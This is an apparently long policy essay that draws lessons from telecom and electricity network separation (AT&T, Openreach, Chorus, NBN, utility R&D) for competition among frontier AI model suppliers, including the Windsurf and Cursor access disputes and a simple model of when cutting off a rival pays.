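The Telecommunications Act of 1996 replaced the decree. It let the regional companies offer long distance outside their own territories immediately. A company could offer it inside its territory only after satisfying the FCC that it had met a 14-point checklist for opening its local network to competitors. One of the most important points was access to the company's operational support systems, the software that takes orders, switches customers between companies and schedules repairs. The FCC gave its first approval, for New York, in December 1999 and its last in December 2003.

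Requiring access to these systems worked fairly well, and Jamison and Sichter regard it as proof that conduct rules work better than separation. But the regional companies opened their systems to end a ban that kept them out of a market they badly wanted to enter. A regulator that imposes the same rule on a company already in every market can't offer that reward.

By then the boundary between local and long-distance service mattered less and less. Mobile plans didn't distinguish between the two, and customers wanted to buy all their service from one company. SBC, one of the regional companies, bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name, while Verizon, which also descended from the regional companies, bought MCI. The separation had lasted about two decades.

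### Two American states try to separate the local network

The AT&T breakup left each local network in the same company as local retail service. Two states tried to split the two into separate companies under one parent.

Rochester Telephone, in New York State, volunteered in 1993 to separate its network business, hoping for lighter regulation of its competitive business. From 1995 its network company had its own board and debt and had to sell to all retailers on equal terms. The state still fined the company more than $1 million for poor service in 1996 and 1997, and rivals kept arguing about wholesale prices, as they did everywhere else. By 2005 the network company had lost about 23 per cent of its lines to competitors, while Verizon, which had not separated, had lost 25 per cent in the same state.

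Pennsylvania ordered Verizon's predecessor to separate fully in 1999 and expected this to take about a year. The company appealed and estimated the cost at $800 million up front and $200 million a year, against annual revenue in the state of $4.4 billion. It had a strong incentive to estimate high, and the judge handling the case complained that it had not supplied enough cost information. In March 2001 the state commission switched to functional separation, partly because it had realised that full separation would need just as much oversight. Later that year it dropped functional separation too and kept only conduct rules.

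Both cases show how much of the work comes after the order to separate. Pennsylvania still had to decide who would serve customers that no company wanted, who would receive the subsidies for universal service, and whether to move existing customers to new companies. Neither case shows what a well-run separation can do for competition, since Pennsylvania never carried its separation out and Rochester was one mid-sized city.

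### Openreach and equivalence of inputs

Britain made functional separation work for longer than any other country. In 2005 BT made legally binding promises to Ofcom because it wanted to avoid a competition inquiry that could have led to its breakup. Openreach, BT's new division for the local network, opened in January 2006 with its own staff, brand and management.

The central promise was "equivalence of inputs", which meant that for most of the important products, BT's retail divisions had to buy what their rivals bought, at the same price, with the same delivery times and through the same ordering systems. This was stricter than a promise of similar service, because a slow or faulty system also hurt BT's own sales. It also made cheating easier to detect, because one system recorded both sets of orders and a monitor could compare them. But BT had to rebuild computer systems it had designed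 for one integrated company, which took years.

BT also created an Equality of Access Board, a committee with a majority of independent members, to monitor compliance from inside the company. Its staff could investigate complaints, and it reported breaches to Ofcom. Like the compliance officers in European electricity, the board had access to information but did not run the network.

The most serious breach concerned Ethernet lines, the high-speed connections that Openreach supplied to large businesses and to other telecoms companies. Openreach had to pay compensation when it installed one late. A clause called "deemed consent" let it assume, in certain circumstances outside its control, that the customer had agreed to a later date. As BT later acknowledged, Openreach had applied the clause inadequately and retrospectively, which reduced what it owed. The case moved slowly:

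| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2013 to December 2014 | Openreach misuses the clause |
| July to August 2015 | An external auditor examines its practices |
| 14 August 2015 | Vodafone, a customer and rival, brings a formal dispute |
| 6 November 2015 | Ofcom opens its own investigation |
| 8 January 2016 | Ofcom rules on Vodafone's dispute |
| 27 March 2017 | Ofcom announces a £42 million fine |

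Ofcom's *Investigation into BT's use of the Deemed Consent Mechanism* (2015) originally covered conduct from September 2012, and its *Dispute relating to BT's use of Deemed Consent* (2016) dealt separately with Vodafone's claim. The £42 million fine, announced in WiredGov's *BT to be fined £42m for breaching contracts with telecoms providers* (2017), came more than four years after the misconduct began. The trade news site ISPreview reports that the fine included a 30 per cent discount for admitting liability, so it would otherwise have been £60 million. BT also had to compensate the other companies. It put the cost at about £300 million, which was probably a greater deterrent than the fine.

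Equivalence of inputs could not have prevented this. When Openreach is late and withholds £1,000 from a rival, the BT group is £1,000 better off, whereas withholding it from BT's own retail division only moves money within the group. The group can therefore profit from treating every customer equally badly, and a monitor who looks only for unequal treatment may miss it.

Ofcom also had trouble getting reliable information, much as the FCC had with AT&T. During the Ethernet investigation, Ofcom found that BT had breached its duties over three information requests, one of them from September 2014. In a separate case, Ofcom used BT's figures to propose price controls in 2017, then had reason to believe the figures were inaccurate or incomplete. Moving staff into a separate division does little to solve this problem, because the regulator still has to get its figures from the company it regulates.

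A simple service standard was much easier to police. For the 11 months to March 2017, BT could take more than 159 working days on at most 3 per cent of Ethernet orders. It exceeded that time on 3.18 per cent, and Ofcom (2017) had identified the breach by August. Ofcom imposed no penalty because the miss was narrow and Openreach's service had improved overall.

By 2016 Ofcom had decided that functional separation did not go far enough. Equal ordering systems had reduced everyday discrimination, but BT could still put its own interests first when deciding where and when to build new networks. This led to the legal separation agreed in 2017, under which BT kept control of Openreach's budget. BT (2017) said Openreach already had a majority-independent board in January 2017, but employees did not transfer to the new company until October 2018. Getting from the first promises to a working legal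 separation took 13 years.

### Separation as the price of a new network

New Zealand began much as Britain did, by making Telecom New Zealand, the former state monopoly, run its network as a separate division from 2008. The government then offered to help pay for a national fibre network, but only with partners that did not sell retail services. Telecom's shareholders voted for a full split, and in November 2011 its network became a separately owned company, Chorus. Chorus won the contracts for most of the country, with up to NZ$929 million of public finance.

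The split largely removed Chorus's reason to favour one retailer over another, and the main dispute shifted to prices. In 2013 the regulator ordered a large cut in what Chorus could charge for broadband over its old copper lines. Chorus said the cut threatened its ability to finance the fibre network, and the government commissioned an independent review of its finances. The network still reached about 87 per cent of the population by the end of 2022, on schedule.

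Australia chose to build a new network instead of dividing the old one. In 2006 it imposed a weak form of functional separation on Telstra, its dominant telephone company. In 2009 the government created NBN Co, a public company, to build a national broadband network and sell only to retailers. Telstra agreed to move its customers to the new network and rent out its ducts, in a deal worth about A$11 billion. In February 2012 the competition regulator accepted Telstra's plan to separate this way.

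Telstra stayed integrated until its customers had moved to the new network, so the regulator had to monitor interim rules on equal treatment for most of a decade. A new government changed the design in 2013 to reuse much of the old copper, and NBN Co did not declare the initial network complete until December 2020. The split removed one conflict of interest but created a pricing problem. NBN Co charged retailers for each unit of shared capacity as well as for each line, and many bought too little capacity, so connections slowed in the evenings. This is close to the textbook case of a per-unit charge discouraging use. NBN Co later changed its prices to include more capacity.

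Telecom Italia's split was voluntary, and its main purpose was to reduce debt. On 1 July 2024 the company sold its fixed network to a group led by KKR, an American investment firm, in a deal worth up to €22 billion. The Italian state took a minority stake. The sale cut Telecom Italia's debt by about €14 billion and moved roughly 20,000 employees to the network company, FiberCop. Telecom Italia remains a major customer of FiberCop under a long-term contract, so the two still depend heavily on each other. The split's effects on fibre construction and retail prices will take longer to judge than its financial effects.

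### Did separation slow broadband investment?

Economists and regulators argued about this most fiercely around 2010, when several countries were considering the British model. In *Vertical Separation of Telecommunications Networks* (2010), Crandall, Eisenach and Litan examined Australia, Italy, New Zealand, Sweden and Britain. They concluded that separation was likely to impose significant costs without measurably increasing the number of people with broadband. They argued on theoretical grounds that a separated network company has less reason to invest in new technology. But all five countries had introduced separation only since 2002, which left little time to observe decisions about networks that last for decades, and Australia's version involved little actual separation.

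*Next Generation Connectivity* (2010), a review by Harvard University's Berkman Center, was much more favourable to open access. The FCC commissioned the review, and the Ford and MacArthur foundations funded it. It found that many of the countries with the best broadband had required the old monopolies to share their lines, and it treated functional separation as one way to make sharing work. Few of those countries had separated their networks, so this was mainly evidence about access rules. TELUS, a Canadian telephone company, disputed similar claims in a report to the Canadian government, including the claim that British separation had left investment unharmed. TELUS would have had to share its own network under such access rules.

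Britain's early results gave the critics some support. *Did Separating Openreach from British Telecom Benefit Consumers*, a paper on the website of the consultancy Criterion Economics, found that functional separation had lowered prices but that Britain lagged behind comparable countries in investing in new networks. In 2017 fibre reached only about 3 per cent of British homes and businesses, compared with roughly 70 per cent of homes in Spain. According to the consultancy Oxera (2018), Spain had considered separation but did not adopt it.

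Britain then separated Openreach more strictly and built fibre much faster, making it available to about 78 per cent of homes by 2025. Stricter separation may have helped, but Ofcom had also given Openreach more freedom over fibre prices and made it easier for rivals to use its ducts and poles. Dozens of new companies had also started to build. Spain had opened its former monopoly's ducts to rivals about a decade earlier, and New Zealand had lent its network companies public money. These policies probably explain more of the difference in fibre coverage than the degree of separation.

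## Innovation after separation

Coverage figures measure how fast companies installed fibre, a technology that already existed, but separation may also affect who invents the next technology. The breakup of AT&T is a good test because the company owned Bell Labs, whose researchers invented the transistor, the solar cell and the Unix operating system. When the split took effect in 1984, the *New York Times* expected new technologies to "rush forward", but warned that Bell Labs might give up long-term research for product development.

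### Patents after the AT&T breakup

Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared technologies in which AT&T had been active with closely related ones, from the same patent subclasses, in which it had not. They classed 232 technologies as affected because the Bell System (AT&T and its subsidiaries) had received at least five patents in each between 1965 and 1974. Within digital transmission, for example, data switching was affected and Morse code equipment was not. They used only patents by inventors living in the United States, because a foreign company's American patent may protect something it had already developed at home.

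Patenting in the two groups followed a similar trend until AT&T agreed to the breakup in 1982. From then until 1990, the affected technologies had 19 per cent more patents than expected from the comparison group, or about 1,065 more a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 7 to 31 per cent.

Companies unrelated to Bell account for the whole increase. Firms that had patented before produced 63 per cent of it, mostly in fields they already knew, and newcomers produced the rest. The breakup had given these firms new customers. The share of equipment that the Bell companies bought from Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986. Inventors also tried a wider range of approaches. The number of narrow subfields with at least one new patent rose by 7 per cent, and new patents cited Bell's patents less often.

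Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate that Bell's successor companies filed about 107 fewer patents a year than Bell would have filed without the breakup, a reduction of 24 per cent. For comparison, they built a "synthetic" Bell from companies whose earlier patenting resembled Bell's: 49 per cent IBM, 40 per cent Kodak and 11 per cent General Electric. Using a similar method, they estimate that the successors produced about 16 more important patents a year than expected, an increase of 37 per cent. They counted a patent as important if it was among the most cited 10 per cent in its field and year. A blend of other large companies is a rough substitute for Bell, so the exact figures are less certain than the broader finding that Bell's best work did not collapse.

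A patent shows that someone disclosed a new, useful and non-obvious invention, but not that anyone bought it. Patent counts also miss whatever companies keep secret. Bell Labs developed an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T neither patented nor sold it because managers feared that people would make fewer calls if their conversations could be recorded.

Companies can also patent more without inventing more. Software became easier to patent in 1981, and in 1982 Congress created a specialised court for patent appeals, which may have made patents more attractive. These changes probably don't explain the result. Without software and data patents, the increase is still 16 per cent. Research spending also rose, from about 4 to 6 per cent of sales, in a sample of telecoms companies that excluded Bell and its successors.

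The comparison group is also flawed because it includes technologies, such as packet routing, that are themselves part of telecommunications. If the breakup encouraged work on those too, the true effect was larger than 19 per cent. Coincidence is harder to rule out with only one breakup, so Watzinger and Schnitzer also examined Standard Oil, which had used its control of oil transport to exclude rivals until a court divided it in 1911. After that breakup, patents in oil-related technologies rose by about 15 per cent relative to similar fields.

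### Sharing patents without splitting the company

The government had tried to divide AT&T once before. In 1949 it sued to separate Western Electric from the rest of the company, but the Defense Department relied on Bell Labs for military research and lobbied against a split. The 1956 settlement left AT&T whole but required it to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications.

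*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's old ones. It matched each Bell patent with others from the same year and technology that had received the same number of citations before the lawsuit. From 1955 to 1960, citations to the Bell patents were 17 per cent higher than expected, at about 0.135 per patent per year instead of 0.115. That adds up to roughly 1,000 extra citations across all the patents in the settlement.

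After the settlement, young, small companies and individual inventors increased their citations of Bell's patents by 32 per cent, and everyone else by only 6 per cent. Bell had previously preferred to trade licences with companies that had useful patents, which put small inventors at a disadvantage. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse already had such agreements, so the settlement excluded them from the free licences. They did not start citing Bell's patents more often, which makes it less likely that citations rose elsewhere simply because Bell's technologies had become fashionable.

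Almost all the increase came from outside telecommunications, where 58 per cent of the patents had their main use. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the lawsuit with helping to start the commercial semiconductor industry. Within telecommunications, Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in citations. A rival could now copy Bell's telephone equipment for free but had almost nobody to sell it to, because AT&T's local companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other manufacturers' telephones.

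The two settlements suggest that sharing technology encourages innovation when the firms that receive it can also reach customers. If the technology's owner controls access to those customers, encouraging innovation probably also requires a structural change or an effective access rule. The comparison is far from perfect, since the settlements came almost 30 years apart. The 1956 settlement also kept AT&T out of the industries where innovation increased, so a start-up using a Bell patent did not have to compete with Bell. Free licences might achieve less if the owner can enter its licensees' markets, as an AI developer usually can.

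### What happened to Bell Labs

In 1984 AT&T kept most of Bell Labs, along with its factories and long-distance business. The regional telephone companies shared a smaller research organisation, Bellcore. AT&T's research and development budget grew from about $2 billion at the breakup to $2.7 billion in 1988, according to a 1989 *Fortune* article quoted by Watzinger and Schnitzer. About a tenth of the Labs' budget still went to basic research, and the Labs' president said that ideas were becoming products about 30 per cent faster.

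Work at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990 later earned four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards, the highest honour in computer science. Some of that work came before the split, including Horst Störmer and Daniel Tsui's prizewinning physics discovery in 1982. But Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, joined only in 1988.

The sharper decline followed a second, voluntary separation in 1996, when AT&T spun off its equipment business, along with most of Bell Labs, as Lucent. Lucent prospered at first, but it began to miss its profit targets in 2000, and its sales collapsed as heavily indebted telephone companies stopped buying equipment. Its revenue fell from about $38 billion in 1999 to under $9 billion in 2003, partly because it had spun off some of its own businesses. Lucent cut research, merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and largely abandoned basic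 physics in 2008. Nokia bought the combined company in 2016. Watzinger and Schnitzer's reassuring results do not cover this period because their data end in 1990.

Some people conclude that long-term research needs an integrated monopoly to pay for it. When AT&T founded Bell Labs in 1925, nobody knew which sciences would help with telephony, but AT&T made equipment, ran the lines and sold the calls, so it could expect to use almost any discovery somewhere. Regulators set its prices to cover its costs plus a return, so customers paid for much of the research through their telephone bills. Lucent had no steady income like this when its equipment sales collapsed. If AT&T had not been broken up, revenue from local calls might well have protected Bell Labs.

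A monopoly could pay for a laboratory like Bell Labs but was not enough to produce one, since American electricity companies also had monopolies and regulated prices and produced nothing comparable. *Deregulation, Restructuring and Changing R&D Paradigms in the US Electric Utility Industry* (Cohen and Sanyal, 2005) reports that the utilities obtained no patents, and neither did their joint research institute, EPRI, before 1990. One likely reason is that AT&T made its own equipment, while utilities bought theirs from companies such as General Electric.

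Customers also paid for research they could not use. A 1934 investigation found that Bell was using fewer than half of its 9,255 patents. Schnitzer and Watzinger point out that Finland had mobile phones two years before the United States, although Bell Labs had developed much of the technology. That delay was partly the FCC's fault, because it took about a decade to authorise the service. Still, steady funding seems to matter more to basic research than vertical integration does, and a government can provide that funding without protecting a monopoly.

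### Electricity research after liberalisation

Electricity companies cut research heavily around the time of their reforms. Jamasb and Pollitt (2015), in *Why and How to Subsidise Energy R+D*, report these figures for electricity research in the European Union, in 2004 prices:

| Spending by | 1985 | 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity companies | €3,774 million | €1,063 million | −72% |
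| National governments | €4,692 million | €1,916 million | −59% |
| The European Union | €557 million | €425 million | −24% |
| Equipment manufacturers | About €7,900 million | About €7,900 million | None |

*Powering Progress* (Sanyal and Cohen, 2009) found that US utilities' research spending fell by 78.6 per cent after restructuring. *The effect of deregulation on environmental research by electric utilities* (Sanyal, 2007) found that deregulation reduced US utilities' environmental research by 40 per cent.

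The simplest explanation is that research became financially risky. Cohen and Sanyal describe it as essentially costless to a regulated utility, which could add approved spending to customers' bills whether or not the project succeeded. A generator in a competitive market has to recover that spending through sales, at prices set partly by rivals that may have spent nothing on research.

Uncertainty also mattered. Utilities cut research early in restructuring, or even when they only expected it. Spending recovered somewhat once the new rules became clear, but it fell again when states enacted the laws, so uncertainty can't be the whole explanation.

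A third possibility is that separation created companies too small to support research. In Jamasb and Pollitt (2005), *Deregulation and R&D in Network Industries*, this is one of the main suspects, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Suppose a company's research budget is proportional to its size raised to the power *e*. Splitting it into *n* equal companies then multiplies total research by

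n^(1 − e)

Studies using data from around 1970 put *e* between about 1.3 and 1.6. At 1.4, dividing a company in two reduces total research by 24 per cent. Later estimates are mostly between 0.84 and 1, and at 0.9 the same split would increase research by 7 per cent. Even so, a company may need a minimum size to do any research, and companies that only distributed or transmitted power did very little research.

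Other causes of the decline had little to do with separation. British government spending on energy research was already falling by 1980, and much of the later decline was in nuclear research. Jamasb and Pollitt also cite a study of 70 generating companies in 15 countries, in which introducing a wholesale market reduced research more than network access rules or retail competition did. This suggests that competition between generators cut research budgets more than opening up the grid did.

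Inventions did not fall in line with spending. Britain's former state electricity companies almost stopped patenting, but electricity's share of all British patents hardly changed, and patents for wind and solar power reached a record in 2011. That record was probably due more to government support for renewables than to liberalisation. International equipment manufacturers also patented more, though they did little of the work in Britain. The American evidence is less encouraging. One study found that patenting by equipment manufacturers fell by about 20 per cent after deregulation began in 1992, but it did not explain why their patenting had risen by half in the previous six years.

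### Britain pays its networks to experiment

Local network companies have particularly weak reasons to innovate because they have no competitors and the regulator may eventually pass any savings on to customers. From 2005 Ofgem let Britain's electricity distributors recover up to 90 per cent of approved innovation spending from customers, subject to a cap. A £1 million trial could therefore cost the company as little as £100,000. The distributors' innovation spending rose quickly from a very low level.

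The Low Carbon Networks Fund followed, with up to £500 million for 2010 to 2015, about five times as much per year as the previous support. Companies could choose small projects themselves but had to compete for funding for large ones, and Ofgem could pay an extra reward for good results. According to Ofgem (2017), the fund was meant to reproduce the incentives that unregulated companies have to innovate.

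The Low Carbon Networks Fund (LCNF) produced few patents, but the distributors were mostly trying out equipment that manufacturers had already developed and owned, so whether they kept using it is a better measure of the fund. According to Ofgem, Pöyry's *An Independent Evaluation of the LCNF* (2016) estimated net benefits of about £1 billion, three times the cost, if the companies that ran the trials adopted the results. If every distributor in Great Britain did so, the benefits could reach £4.8 billion to £8.1 billion.

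These are mostly forecasts. The benefits customers had received by 2016 came to only about a third of the cost, though new grid equipment lasts for decades and many projects had barely finished. Innovate UK (2026), reviewing Ofgem's later Strategic Innovation Fund, still found several limitations in the projects' own cost-benefit analyses and called better reporting a critical priority.

Jamasb and Pollitt argue that general taxation should fund the scheme. Charging customers is convenient, but poorer households spend a larger share of their income on energy, and many of the benefits, such as lower emissions, go to everyone.

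### Which research needs separate funding

After separation, innovation increases mainly among suppliers and rivals that already had the skills but could not reach customers. The formerly integrated company usually spends less on research or files fewer patents, and tends to favour work that will bring returns soon. Jamasb and Pollitt describe a study of 17 former telephone monopolies, mostly European, which published fewer scientific papers as liberalisation approached but filed more patents. Competition therefore seems to support applied research reasonably well where companies can sell the results.

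Separation does much less for basic research and for environmental work that mainly benefits the public. Projects that span several parts of a divided industry also suffer, because each company would rather the others paid. In the American electricity industry, the National Academies found that fragmentation had allowed more experimentation but had made utilities wary of paying for research whose costs they might not recover.

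Replacement funding also has to arrive early. American utilities cut research before restructuring took effect. Jamasb and Pollitt warn that a sudden increase in funding may achieve little at first because research teams take years to build. Britain privatised its electricity industry in 1990 but did not introduce its first network innovation scheme until 2005.

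## Whether a frontier model is a bottleneck

The evidence from utility unbundling mostly concerns networks that rivals could not afford to copy, so it applies to AI only if frontier models are also hard to replace. A start-up that makes a coding tool needs a model and usually can't train one. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, put the cost of training at up to hundreds of millions of dollars. But most electricity retailers can't afford a power station either, and generation is still the competitive part of that industry. Whether a frontier model is a bottleneck depends on whether the start-up can get a good enough model elsewhere when one supplier turns it away.

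### The natural monopoly argument

Tejas Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning has features of a natural monopoly. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek made a similar case in 2023 about foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build applications. As Ramzanali and Rajan summarise the argument, training data and specialised chips are scarce, and developers have high fixed costs and low variable costs. They also cite a 2024 RAND study by Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk as finding such features.

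A market can have some features of a natural monopoly without being one. Suppose training a frontier model costs $10 billion and running it for every customer costs $20 billion. One developer could serve the market for $30 billion, while three developers that each train a model would spend $50 billion in total, or 67 per cent more. If demand grew fivefold and training still cost $10 billion, the totals would be $110 billion and $130 billion, a difference of only 18 per cent. One firm would still be cheapest, but customers might be willing to pay the extra for a choice of suppliers.

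In practice, training budgets have grown along with demand. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) reports an estimate that developing models costs $102.5 billion a year, while companies spend $176.8 billion on using AI. Developers choose much of this fixed cost themselves because each wants a better model than the others, a form of competition that a local electricity network doesn't face. The formula for natural monopoly also assumes that every firm makes the same product, but a second frontier model may do some tasks better than the first.

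### Three suppliers, in a changing order

The latest market shares come from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), the venture capital firm's November report on corporate AI spending. It estimates that Anthropic receives 55 per cent of what companies spend on model APIs, OpenAI 31 per cent and Google 9 per cent. A year earlier the shares were 40, 27 and 21 per cent. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the squared shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The index for these three suppliers alone rose from about 2,770 to 4,070. Under the American merger guidelines of 2023, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800.

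Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and its report draws on a survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers. Other surveys produce quite different rankings. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports that 162 companies named their main platform for building AI agents in August 2026. Of these, 33 per cent named OpenAI, 24 per cent Google and 11 per cent Anthropic. An earlier survey, in a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56 per cent. The surveys count different things, so they don't really contradict each other, and the same few companies lead in all of them, but the exact figure of 55 per cent deserves little weight.

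The ranking of those companies changes quickly, and they lose customers in a way that an electricity network does not. Menlo Ventures' *Mid-Year LLM Report 2025* (2025), which measured usage instead of spending, found that OpenAI's share of the corporate market fell from half at the end of 2023 to a quarter by mid-2025. Google then lost more than half its share of API spending in one year.

Many companies also buy from more than one supplier. In a panel of about 1,000 companies that a16z cites, roughly 85 per cent used OpenAI and 55 per cent used Anthropic, so at least 40 per cent used both. For these companies, switching may mean little more than sending more work to a supplier they already use.

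### Open weights and falling prices

The best open-weight models are some months behind the frontier. From September 2025 to September 2026, their share of American companies' usage rose from 11 to 19 per cent, but their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 per cent. 岳 explains that this is because open-weight models cost about $0.13 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), against $0.70 for closed models. Chinese models accounted for 89 per cent of spending on open models, and Moonshot's Kimi alone for 61 per cent. A company that can't use Chinese models, perhaps because its own customers object, therefore has a much weaker alternative.

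The research group Epoch AI estimates that the price of any given level of capability is falling about 13-fold a year, a figure *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) also cites. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year. This makes it hard for anyone to monopolise an existing capability for long.

It does much less for a start-up whose customers want the best model available today. In July 2026, list prices for a million output tokens ranged from $4.25 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to $50 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026). TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* reports that Anthropic earned more than any competitor that month, although its tokens cost more. That would be very hard to explain if buyers regarded frontier models as interchangeable.

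Ramzanali and Rajan worry about a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has monopoly power only for the months after a major release. They think this could be worse for application developers than an ordinary monopoly, because early advantages compound when technology changes quickly. They add that if models become better than people at improving models, the same company might stay in the lead. Neither point makes today's models a bottleneck like the local loop, but a start-up can fail in the six months it takes a rival model to catch up.

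### Windsurf

The first well-known test involved Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool let users choose between models from several developers. By April 2025, Windsurf had annual recurring revenue of $100 million, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for about $3 billion. On 5 May, the press reported the two had reached a deal.

Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than five days' notice that it would lose most of its direct access to the Claude 3 models. Windsurf had already failed to get direct access to the new Claude 4 models. Anthropic said it was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had wanted to pay for the full capacity, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*, a news digest from DeepLearning.AI.

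Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was more direct at a conference that week, saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that Kaplan gave the takeover as the main reason for cutting Windsurf's access and limited computing capacity as another. A third possible motive is that Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, competed with Windsurf.

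Windsurf coped, but with difficulty. It soon found other companies that could supply the Claude 3 models but not Claude 4, so users needed their own Anthropic API keys for Claude 4. Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access* reports that Windsurf removed direct access to the affected models for free users and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Some users still left. American Bazaar reports that one of them, the developer Ronald Mannak, moved to Cursor, a rival coding tool, because Claude 4 was easier to use there. Mannak remained an indirect customer of Anthropic but did not subscribe to Claude Code.

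OpenAI never completed the purchase, partly because Windsurf was concerned about how OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would affect its product. In July 2025 Google paid $2.4 billion to hire Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders and to license its technology. Cognition, another maker of coding agents, bought the rest of the company. Windsurf later offered more than 20 models, including Anthropic's, and its default model was based on Claude. The cut did not shut Windsurf out of the market permanently, but it came at a bad time, while the company was being sold.

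### Cursor and the disputes of 2026

Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services to build a competing product. Google's and OpenAI's narrower terms forbid developing competing models. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) points out that Anthropic could apply its wording to almost any coding, legal or financial tool that competes with its own. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI, which it said had used Claude to test GPT-5 before launch. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Anthropic's customer Cursor.

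Cursor had been one of Anthropic's biggest buyers, reportedly providing 40 to 50 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at one point. The success of Claude Code prompted Cursor to rely less on the frontier developers. According to Amplifying, Cursor built its Composer models on Moonshot's open-weight models and said that over 85 per cent of Composer 2.5 was its own work. Cursor then joined a company with a frontier model when SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Cursor (2026) said the deal gave it access to the world's largest fleet of AI chips for building stronger models.

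Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide its next model, Astra. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* attributes the decision to past breaches of contract by Musk's companies, and refers to Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The contract gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, so OpenAI would have lost that right if it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved.

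The cut-off never happened. OpenAI extended the deadline in November, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that includes Astra and has stronger protections for how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build the same week. Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that even if the cut-off had gone ahead, developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the tool with their own API keys.

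These cases show that model suppliers are willing to refuse rivals and that large customers can often work around a refusal. To do so, Cursor needed an open-weight model, a large engineering team and a buyer with enormous computing power. A ten-person start-up would have at most the open-weight model.

### When would cutting off a rival pay?

Mannak's move to Cursor shows that the foreclosure test needs one more term here, for users who go to another tool that runs on the same model. As in the network example, *a* is the supplier's margin on access (now per user per month), *m* its margin on a direct sale, and *d* the share of the rival's users who come over to it. If a further share *r* move to another tool that buys the same model, cutting off the rival pays when

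d·m + r·a > a

The supplier loses *a* on every other user, including those who stay with the rival and switch to a different model. Since *d* and *r* can't add up to more than 1, a cut-off can be profitable only if *m* is larger than *a*. A supplier that sells its own coding tool at a thin margin to win market share has no immediate reason to push users towards it.

Suppose *m* is $10. The table shows the monthly result for every 100 users of the rival tool. The figures are illustrative because no supplier publishes these margins.

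| Access margin | Few users follow the model (d = 0.1, r = 0.1) | Many users follow it (d = 0.5, r = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | Supplier loses $440 | Supplier gains $80 |
| $2 | Supplier loses $80 | Supplier gains $360 |

In this example, switching determines whether the cut-off is profitable, and the access margin changes only the size of the gain or loss. At intermediate values of *d*, however, the margin determines whether the cut-off is profitable. If *r* stays at 0.1, the cut-off becomes profitable when *d* passes 0.18 at the lower access margin and 0.54 at the higher one. The most useful missing fact is therefore how many users follow a model when their tool loses it. Nobody seems to have measured this, although Windsurf and Anthropic presumably have the data for one case.

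The utility examples also had a regulator that kept *a* low while customers had no other supplier. No regulator caps API prices. Instead, *a* stays low mainly because models compete, and the same competition lets users stay with their tool when it loses one model. A low access margin and captive users are therefore less likely to occur together in AI than in telephony. If a model has no close rival, its supplier can charge more for access, which reduces the gain from refusing it.

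There are two important exceptions, and both fit the recent disputes. The first is a shortage of computing power. If a supplier has more demand than it can serve, it can resell whatever capacity it takes from a rival. In the table's worst case for the supplier, *a* is $6 and few users follow the model. The capacity that served the rival's 100 users now serves 10 subscribers to the supplier's own tool at $10 each and 90 users of other API customers at $6 each. The supplier earns $640 instead of $600, so it gains $40 from a cut-off that would have lost it $440 without the shortage. In a shortage, refusing a rival is profitable whenever *m* exceeds *a* and at least some users switch to the supplier's tool.

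The shortage of capacity is real. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen something closer to 80-fold, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Anthropic rented capacity from SpaceX, whose AI developers it had banned from Claude in January. So when a supplier refuses a rival and blames capacity, the explanation may be true, and the refusal may still be profitable because it weakens the rival. An outsider would struggle to tell whether the supplier refused because it lacked capacity or because it wanted to weaken the rival.

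The second exception is distillation, in which a model's outputs help to train a competing model. A telephone company that leases a line to a rival does not teach the rival how to build a network. An AI supplier may therefore refuse a rival developer to protect its lead, even if it loses money on every user. Distillation was probably a large part of OpenAI's concern about SpaceX, since the December agreement tightened the rules on outputs. The motive can be legitimate when the customer has broken its contract, but a supplier could also use distillation as an excuse to refuse a coding tool company that trains no models.

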